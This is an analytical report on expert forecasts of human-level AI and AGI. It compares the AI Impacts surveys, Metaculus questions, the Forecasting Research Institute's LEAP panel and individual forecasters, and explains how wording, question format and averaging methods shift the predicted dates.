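Researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably under-represented in AI Impacts' sample. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts acknowledges this and attributes it to these companies publishing less and less at the venues it samples from.

Researchers at frontier labs may well expect HLMI sooner. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the frontier-lab staff about explosive growth scenarios, in which AI systems speed up their own development. The sample was small and the question was related to HLMI timing but not the same, so the result suggests the direction of the bias but not its size.

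If lab staff do give earlier dates, their gradual disappearance from the sample would have biased each round further toward later dates, and opinion across the whole field would have moved more than the fall from 45 years to 18 suggests. But it isn't clear that including them would make the forecast more accurate. They see unpublished systems before anyone else, but they also have careers and money invested in their employers' success.

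### Can AI researchers forecast?

AI Impacts concedes most of this criticism. Grace and colleagues cite research in which subject experts predicted poorly, and the FAQ says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Respondents give such different dates that most must be far off, whatever the true date is.

The team replies that an average can still be fairly accurate when the individual answers are not. This is true if people err in different directions, because their errors cancel out, but not if they share an error. The gap between 17 and 34 years shows that this can happen, because the team assigned the two question formats at random and the averages still differed by a factor of two. At least one of those averages must be badly wrong, and a larger sample would not correct it.

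AI Impacts also argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a reasonable defence of asking researchers, but it isn't evidence for 2042 over, say, 2035 or 2055. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

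AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, so later figures have to come from other polls. Cybernews polled 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed. According to Playtech, another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. About two thirds therefore thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, which would put the median date between about 2029 and 2031.

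That date cannot follow 2042 in the table, because Cybernews's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks and sets no condition on cost. Such a system could exist decades before HLMI. The results are also shares of people who chose each period, as in Michie's poll, rather than probabilities like those AI Impacts combines.

The samples also differ. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from six selective venues. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed preprints, and Playtech does not report how many people it invited. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of the field, the share who think AGI exists could be between about 14% and 30%.

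Some answers suggest that respondents understood the terms in different ways. Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and two thirds said that it existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 held both views. They may expect the breakthrough very soon, or believe that it has already happened. Of those who answered the question about superintelligence, which would considerably surpass the best human experts across many fields, 5.9% said that it already existed.

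The poll took place 22 months after AI Impacts' fourth round, and AI systems improved a great deal in that time, so some of the difference between 2042 and about 2030 may be a real change of opinion. Finding out how much would require asking the old HLMI question to a new sample from the same six venues.

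## Why does the wording of the question move the date by decades?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2116. The two targets look nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. They assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of people is an unlikely cause. The gap also appears in every round:

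| Round | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL | Years ahead | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio's news report.

### Does one target imply the other?

HLMI requires machines that do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL requires that, for any occupation, people could build machines to "carry out the task" better and more cheaply than human workers. This wording treats an occupation as a task. If an occupation is one large task or a bundle of small ones, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The reverse is less certain, because people also do tasks that belong to no occupation. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but researchers expect it much later.

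High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would guarantee that full automation of labor (FAOL) is possible, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. Yet in the combined 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 50% chance of existing by 2047, while FAOL did not reach 20% until 2051, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts.

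A surgeon's tasks include deciding what to do next and noticing when something is going wrong, even if these don't come to mind when someone reads the word "task". A respondent who defended this order by saying that a job is more than its tasks would be overlooking tasks like these.

### What could explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round were still unsure. The two questions differ in several ways, and the evidence about each difference is indirect.

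"Task" may suggest something short and well defined, such as transcribing a recording, while "occupation" suggests years of varied work. A 2018 survey gives this idea some support. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked when AI could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and the median answer was 50 years. That is close to the 45 years for HLMI in 2016 and far from the 120 years for FAOL, which they considered logically equivalent to HLMI. Their standard was a little lower, though, because AI only had to match a typical person.

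The earlier questions may matter as much as the wording. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and gave a date for it. Anyone who has just done this will probably give a late date for all occupations, since the process isn't complete until the last one is automated. Respondents had no such preparation for the HLMI question. The FAOL dates may therefore be more carefully considered, even though they look odd beside other forecasts.

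The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, so some respondents may have overlooked the instruction to consider only feasibility and thought about adoption as well. But this would explain the entire gap only if respondents expected employers to take about seventy years to adopt machines that were already better and cheaper than human workers.

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap. If it were the only difference, and FAOL always arrived with HLMI, the chance of FAOL by 2047 would be at least 50% times the chance of undisrupted science. For that to be below 20%, researchers would have to think that science had less than a 40% chance of avoiding a major disruption before 2047.

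The most likely causes are the preliminary questions and the wording of the targets. The survey team could separate their effects by asking some people about full automation of labor (FAOL) without the preliminary questions, and asking others to name the hardest task they can think of before answering about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and the other 13 gave neither.

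### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years, or fixes the years and asks for probabilities. In 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Gruetzemacher and colleagues objected that nobody had tested the 2016 difference statistically, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the difference reappeared in two larger surveys.

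Adamczewski published the median answers to each question before any curve-fitting or averaging:

| Target | Format | Median answers in 2023 | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2043 |
| HLMI | Fixed years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | 2063 |
| FAOL | Fixed probabilities | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 2093 |
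| FAOL | Fixed years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 | Well after 2073 |

Suppose one researcher gives the answers in the first row. If we draw straight lines between her three points, her answers imply a 23% chance that HLMI arrives within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 77% within 40. If she had received the other format and answered like its typical respondent, she would have given 10%, 30% and 50%. Her date for an even chance would have been 2063 instead of 2043, with no change in what she knows about AI.

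She can give both sets of answers because she probably has no complete probability curve in mind. Few respondents had thought much about the timing of HLMI, so most had to make up numbers on the spot, with the numbers in the question as a starting point. "Within 20 years" may sound soon, which would lead them to give a low probability. Being asked for the year when the chance reaches 50% suggests that there is such a year.

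The fixed-probabilities format is also awkward for sceptics. Someone who doubts that FAOL will ever happen must still enter a number of years or write "never". The team counted "never" as 100,000,000 years, and the resulting means imply that only about 1% of those asked about FAOL and 0.5% of those asked about HLMI wrote it for the 90% mark. In the fixed-years format a sceptic can enter 0%, and at least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years. Müller and Bostrom's earlier questionnaire had a tick box marked "never", and 16.5% of respondents ticked it for the 90% mark, although the question was about a much less capable machine. A decade of progress may have converted some sceptics, but the tick box probably made "never" a more common answer.

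The format also has a large effect on narrower questions. In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities format, about 85% of respondents expected machines to reach that 50% chance by 2043 or earlier.

### How much of human work?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about shares of paid work in their questionnaire and avoided the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI". In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI in Stockholm and at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete answers, 45 of them from the Prague conference.

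The researchers defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, and told respondents that tasks were different from jobs. For instance, AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. They asked about both many specialised systems working together and a single broadly capable system. In either case, the AI had to perform at least as well as a typical person.

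| Share of paid tasks | Type of AI | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| 90% | Many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
| 90% | One system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | About 2050 |
| 99% | Many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
| 99% | One system | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

The median respondent expected AI to take 25 years to reach 90% of tasks and another 25 years to go from 90% to 99%. When a question asks about "every" task or "all" occupations, the answer depends mostly on the few that respondents think are hardest. A small change in wording, from "all" to "nearly all", can therefore move the date by decades.

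Requiring one system to do everything made much less difference. It added 7.5 years at the 90% level and nothing to the median at the 99% level.

In 2018, the same people gave a median estimate of 21.5% for the share of tasks AI could already do. Their median forecasts were 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A straight line between those forecasts reaches half of all tasks after about seven and a half years. When asked directly when AI would have an even chance of reaching half, they said in ten years. This gap is small compared with the one between HLMI and FAOL, perhaps because both questions used the same definition of a task.

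These dates are probably a little earlier than those of AI researchers in general, because people at the Prague conference, which included the annual meeting on AGI, supplied 27% of the complete answers and gave significantly earlier dates than the rest. Fifteen people gave answers of more than 5,000 years for the 99% scenarios, and the team counted these answers as "never".

### The curve and the average

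How analysts fit curves to the answers and average them could also change the date. Adamczewski tested both steps on the 2023 data, and AI Impacts announced the results in December 2024.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that passed through all three of each respondent's points, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Gamma curves often miss some of the points, and for about 15% of respondents the fit was extremely poor. The original fitting method also treated an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, though it changes the odds much more at 99%. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

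The averaging rule matters more, because respondents disagree so strongly. If two people give an event chances of 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first person's estimate is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%. One alternative is to convert each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method gives extreme opinions more weight, which is a mistake if those people are overconfident. It also breaks down on this survey, because so many of the fitted curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year.

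Adamczewski therefore took the median probability for each year, though he said he had very low confidence that this was better than the mean. He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two versions of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
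| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

When the HLMI and FAOL answers are kept separate, using the median instead of the mean hardly changes either 50% date. The merged date of 2073 is later than the HLMI date of 2047 because it includes the FAOL answers. The choice between mean and median mostly affects the early and late dates. The median curve takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, while the averaged HLMI curve takes 79, even though the median curve covers both sets of answers.

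The FAOL date of 2843 comes from a minority who thought FAOL was unlikely for centuries. For 2080 and 2100, most respondents gave probabilities near either zero or 100%. An average of about 50% around that time therefore reflects disagreement, and few respondents would put the probability near 50%.

Merging the questions stops people from quoting only the date they prefer. But no respondent saw the merged question, and the 2073 date depends on giving the two versions equal weight. Adamczewski's other recommendation is easier to accept. He suggests reporting two points on the curve, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

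### Has AGI already arrived?

Every respondent sees written definitions of HLMI and FAOL, but people choose their own definitions of AGI and now disagree about whether it has already arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr. A month later, more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said that AGI already existed, Playtech reported.

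Experts give much later dates when the question sets a stricter test. The test for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* requires AI to outperform even very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 put AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

People who disagree about the date of AGI may agree about what current systems can do. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the same respondents predicted that AI would be able to do 99% of tasks 25 years after it could do 90%. If one person defines AGI as the 90% level and another as the 99% level, their dates will differ by decades even if they expect the same progress. Until a system passes the strictest test in use, anyone who predicted AGI by 2026 can cite a definition under which they were right,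 and their critics can cite one under which they were wrong.

Surveys that use the abbreviation HLMI can define it differently. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence" among participants in its forecasting survey for 2025. It defines this as AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, so a machine that can't wire a house could qualify. At about the same time, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for a machine that can also do physical work. The difference can't be attributed to wording alone, because the surveys also asked different groups of people.

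### What survives a change of wording?

Any one predicted date is unreliable. In 2023, researchers from the same population predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2043 or was more than half a century away, depending on which version of the question they received. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that it tries to avoid misunderstandings by having test respondents say aloud what they think each question means, but these differences remain. It includes all the versions in each survey and keeps the wording nearly identical from one survey to the next, so that it can at least measure how predictions change.

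Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, but the predicted waits fell by similar proportions, 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL. In the next round they fell by 25% and 20%. People whose estimates differed by a factor of about four therefore revised them by similar proportions. The shift was also visible in spite of the question format, since even the 34-year wait from the fixed-years format in 2023 was shorter than the combined wait in 2022.

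In the earlier rounds, from 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. The FAOL date shifts more easily because its combined curve is so flat around the midpoint. The curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, so a five-point change in the average opinion can move the date by a decade. The HLMI curve makes the same climb in 16 years. The FAOL date is so sensitive that Adamczewski's rerun of the original method gave 2110 instead of the published 2116, while the HLMI date stayed at 2047.

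The same wording can also mean different things to respondents at different times. A researcher who has used a chatbot may imagine different things on reading "every task" than they did in 2016. Still, the fall after 2022 appears for both targets and in two successive rounds, so it is much better evidence that opinion changed than 2042 or 2098 is of when human-level AI will arrive.

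## How have forecasting platforms and expert panels moved since 2020?

Two other projects help show how predictions changed between AI Impacts' four surveys and after December 2024, when the survey data ends. Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel of experts every month since the summer of 2025.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

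When a Metaculus question asks for a date, each user enters a probability curve for when the event will happen. Metaculus publishes the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the community prediction.

Suppose five users have median dates of 2027, 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2045. The plain median is 2031. If the first two users updated last week and their forecasts count double, the weighted median is 2029, even if both re-entered their old dates. Very late dates affect this median less than they affect AI Impacts' averaged curve.

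Metaculus users state probabilities instead of buying and selling shares as they would in a betting market, and they receive a score when a question resolves. Both AGI questions stay open until about 2200 unless a system qualifies first, so nobody has yet earned a score on either, and the users' track records come from other subjects. Metaculus warns that individual biases don't balance out if the whole group shares them.

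### What would count as AGI on Metaculus?

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), presumably the physicist and Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, posed the easier of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. Its original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. In August 2020, Metaculus added a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with tests that at least some people could complete. The wording of the harder tests survives in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* and in a forum post that Longterm Wiki also copied.

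| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on Winogrande or a similar set of pronoun puzzles | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge |
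| Mathematics or programming | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS collection at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

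Both questions require a single system to pass all four tests, so a developer cannot qualify with a bundle of separate programs. Under the weak question's rules, for example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem and report its progress while playing the game.

The weak question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a confident and credible statement that it could pass. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the vote happens much later.

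The dates from these two questions don't belong in the same series as AI Impacts' 2042, because neither question tests whether a machine can do people's jobs. A system could pass all four tests in the harder question and still be unable to replace a lawyer or an electrician.

### The fall and the drift

The table gives the median dates at ten points since 2020. The waits are in years.

| Reading | Weak question | Years ahead | Strong question | Years ahead |
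|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 | — | — |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | 20.5 | Mid-2057 | 35 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 6 | 2040 | 18 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | 2.8 | October 2031 | 8.5 |
| February 2025 | — | — | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.6 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| March 2026 | — | — | September 2032 | 6.5 |
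| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 | November 2030 | 4.0 |

In the year to spring 2023, the weak date moved almost 17 years earlier and the strong date about 26. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published soon after the release of GPT-4, attributes these changes mainly to progress in language models. ChatGPT and GPT-4 can't explain most of the change, because it came before either was released. By 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the weak date had already moved at least 14 years earlier, to 2028, and the strong date about 17, to 2040.

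The crowd also grew, from about 20 forecasters on the weak question at first to 747 by 2023, according to The Decoder. The early 2020 forecast of 2050 therefore came from a small group, and the medians do not show how far its members later changed their minds.

Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus forecasts went from 50 years ahead to five. The readings here also show a shorter wait, but a smaller change. The longest wait in the table is 35 years, and the wait on the strong question was between six and seven years when their review appeared in 2026.

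After 2023 the dates stopped falling. An undated copy of the Metaculus page, probably from 2024, gives October 2027 for the weak question and July 2032 for the strong one. The strong date then dipped to April 2030 in February 2025, according to Metaculus, and had returned to 2033 by the end of October. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that several well-known individual forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025.

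For most of 2026 the strong date hardly moved. It was April 2033 in February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and a reader of the AI Futures Project blog found it at February 2033 on 4 September. Over the next seven weeks it moved more than two years earlier, and on 26 October Metaculus had it at 8 November 2030. The weak date had also moved earlier since July, by almost a year.

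AI had produced striking results in mathematics in the meantime. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September an AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. The timing suggests a connection, but a median date doesn't show why people changed their forecasts.

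### Why did the weak date recede while AI improved?

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the weak date moved 16 months later while AI systems' benchmark scores kept rising. Much of the date's shift would have happened even if forecasters had learned only that the question was still open.

On 31 August 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between the first two dates puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026, but no system had qualified by then. Removing that 36% and rescaling the rest, as with AI Impacts' 2016 forecast, moves the median to the date when the original forecast reached 68% (36% plus half of the remaining 64%), which is about July 2029.

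The actual forecast date in July 2026 was August 2028, nearly eleven months earlier. Users may have become slightly more hopeful, or many may not have updated their old forecasts. In either case, the later date is not evidence that they had become more pessimistic.

The same calculation gives a different result for the strong question in 2025. In February, its combined forecast gave a 25% chance by October 2026, a median of April 2030 and a 75% chance by April 2038. By the end of October, the passing of time alone would have moved the median to about December 2031, but it had moved to June 2033. Time therefore explains only about half of the shift, and the rest came from forecasters becoming more cautious.

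A second reason better benchmark scores may not bring the weak date closer is that the criteria require a system to pass all four tests. If forecasters are certain that a system will pass the conversation, pronoun and mathematics tests by 2028 but give the Atari game a 40% chance, their forecast for the whole question can't exceed 40% for that date, however well new models do in mathematics.

One trader in the Manifold prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single system must do everything as a reason for betting against weak AGI. When that market opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025.

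Companies also have little commercial reason to train a leading model on an Atari game from the 1980s or to stage a formal Turing test. For the SAT requirement, a developer would have to know that its training data contained fewer than ten of the exams. The weak date is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will bother to show that a system qualifies. One trader's comment can't show how many Metaculus users think this way, but the argument applies to any question that requires a system to meet every item on a list.

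In the October 2026 reading, the 25% date for the weak question was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. The rules may explain this. The official date is the day a qualifying system first became public, not the day of the ruling, so a forecaster may reasonably give a one-in-four chance that such a system already exists and that the ruling will come later. Some of the 25% may also come from forecasts that nobody has updated.

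Another Metaculus forecast fits badly with these two. Users expect the first superintelligent AI 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak date of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the strong question. Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the strong question. Still, it is hard to see how a superintelligent system with suitable robotic hands could fail to build a model car, so the crowd's answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

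### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. When the institute introduced it, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

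Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, whose employees AI Impacts probably under-represents in its surveys. But the mix of professions seems to matter little. In the first three waves, 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 5%.

Panelists give numerical forecasts and explain their reasoning in writing. They wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves, but they may have put less thought into some of the forecasts. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own "rushed".

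LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. In its first and eighth waves, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These repeated answers are better evidence of a real change of opinion than AI Impacts' separate samples, but the change was small and the question concerned AI's impact, not the date of AGI.

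### LEAP's date for AGI

LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks, and it can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it doesn't rise if they get better by using AI.

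In some respects this is an easier target than AI Impacts' HLMI, since it excludes physical tasks, lets the machine cost more than people, and leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, which could be the hardest ones. But a model that a company uses only internally would not count. A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

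The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it would, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. That three-year difference is small, given that the two groups had disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

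It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. It is the median only of the cases in which AGI arrives before 2100, and these make up 80% of the total. For the overall probability, each figure must shrink by a fifth:

P(by year t) = 0.8 × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | If before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
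| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on the conditional curve, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. The conditional curve is at 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% halfway, in about 2057.

This is only a rough estimate. The conditional curve rises more slowly after 2050 than before, so it probably crosses 62.5% slightly earlier than a straight line does. A larger problem is that 80% and 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers, and it may be that no panelist gave both. The estimate is most reliable if the panelists who most doubt that AGI will arrive also give the latest dates, because the same people are then in the middle of both sets. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers.

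### Will the panel agree, or will it be true?

LEAP's critics object that some of its questions are about what the panelists will say rather than what will happen. The objection first arose over a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030. In late 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

Readers pointed out two mistakes. The panelists had considered which scenario would be closest to reality, and the rapid one could be closest without coming true. The 23% was also a forecast of a vote share, not a probability, because the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

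The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question avoids the vote-share problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer still depends on what the panelists will say. An expert who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040 and that the panel will then argue about it for ten years should answer 2050, and one who expects AGI to arrive but a majority never to agree that it has should give a probability of zero.

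A vote gives a forecast a way to resolve when its target has no agreed test. Metaculus uses a list of narrow tests instead, so it predicts something less important. LEAP's vote would also be hard to hold in 2050, because the panel is due to end in 2028 and someone would first need to reconvene or replace its members. The panelists were therefore predicting the opinion of a hypothetical future panel.

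When LEAP asked its question, the Metaculus forecast for the strong question was late 2032, about 17 years before LEAP's conditional median and 25 years before its overall median. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The strong question requires a robot that can build a model car, which LEAP leaves out, but Metaculus's tests of knowledge and programming are far easier than outperforming strong professionals in every office job. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2030 for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, twenty years before their date for AGI. The superforecasters gave 2047, so forecasting skill alone doesn't seem to lead to early dates.

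LEAP's panel also answered before the Metaculus date fell in September and October 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, many forecasters reconsidered their dates again in November, after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past. The panel's date of 2050 therefore reflects what its members thought in the spring of 2026, and they may well give an earlier one now.

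## How have individual forecasters changed their dates?

LEAP shows whether the same people change their minds, but only on questions that its organisers repeat. Some individuals publish their own forecasts over several years, but these can be hard to compare because people seldom forecast the same thing twice. A second date may be earlier than the first only because the second milestone is easier.

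| Person | Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | May 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| | November 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest person | 2026 |
| Scott Alexander | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| | 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| | April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
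| | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 |
| | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Only Kokotajlo and Lifland gave two dates for the same milestone. Musk's predicted date moved three years earlier in eighteen months, based on statements listed in *Timeline of AI timelines*, although his second prediction was for AI smarter than the smartest person, which sounds harder to achieve than AGI. He gave no probabilities. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI forecasts, responded to Musk's first prediction by challenging him to a $100,000 bet.

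Alexander seems to have moved his forecast later, but his two dates may be consistent. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, could begin before AI can do most office jobs.

A change of tone is even harder to interpret. According to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI would take another decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that AI was dramatically changing his profession. Twyman presents this as a turning point, but Karpathy gave no new date in December, and he could have been astonished by the agents and still expected AGI in 2035.

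When forecasters publish a model, readers can see which assumption was wrong. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when someone could afford it. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. That error alone was enough to make her dates much too late, because over five years, efficiency grows about fourfold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%.

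### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, publishes both its reasons and its definitions. It uses three main milestones:

| Milestone | Approximate meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
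| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work |

The first two could arrive while AI is still poor at law or medicine, and none of the three is a forecast of HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Commentators often conflate them. In *2027*, for example, The Random Archivist moves within a few paragraphs from forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher to the claim that AI systems are about to become superintelligent.

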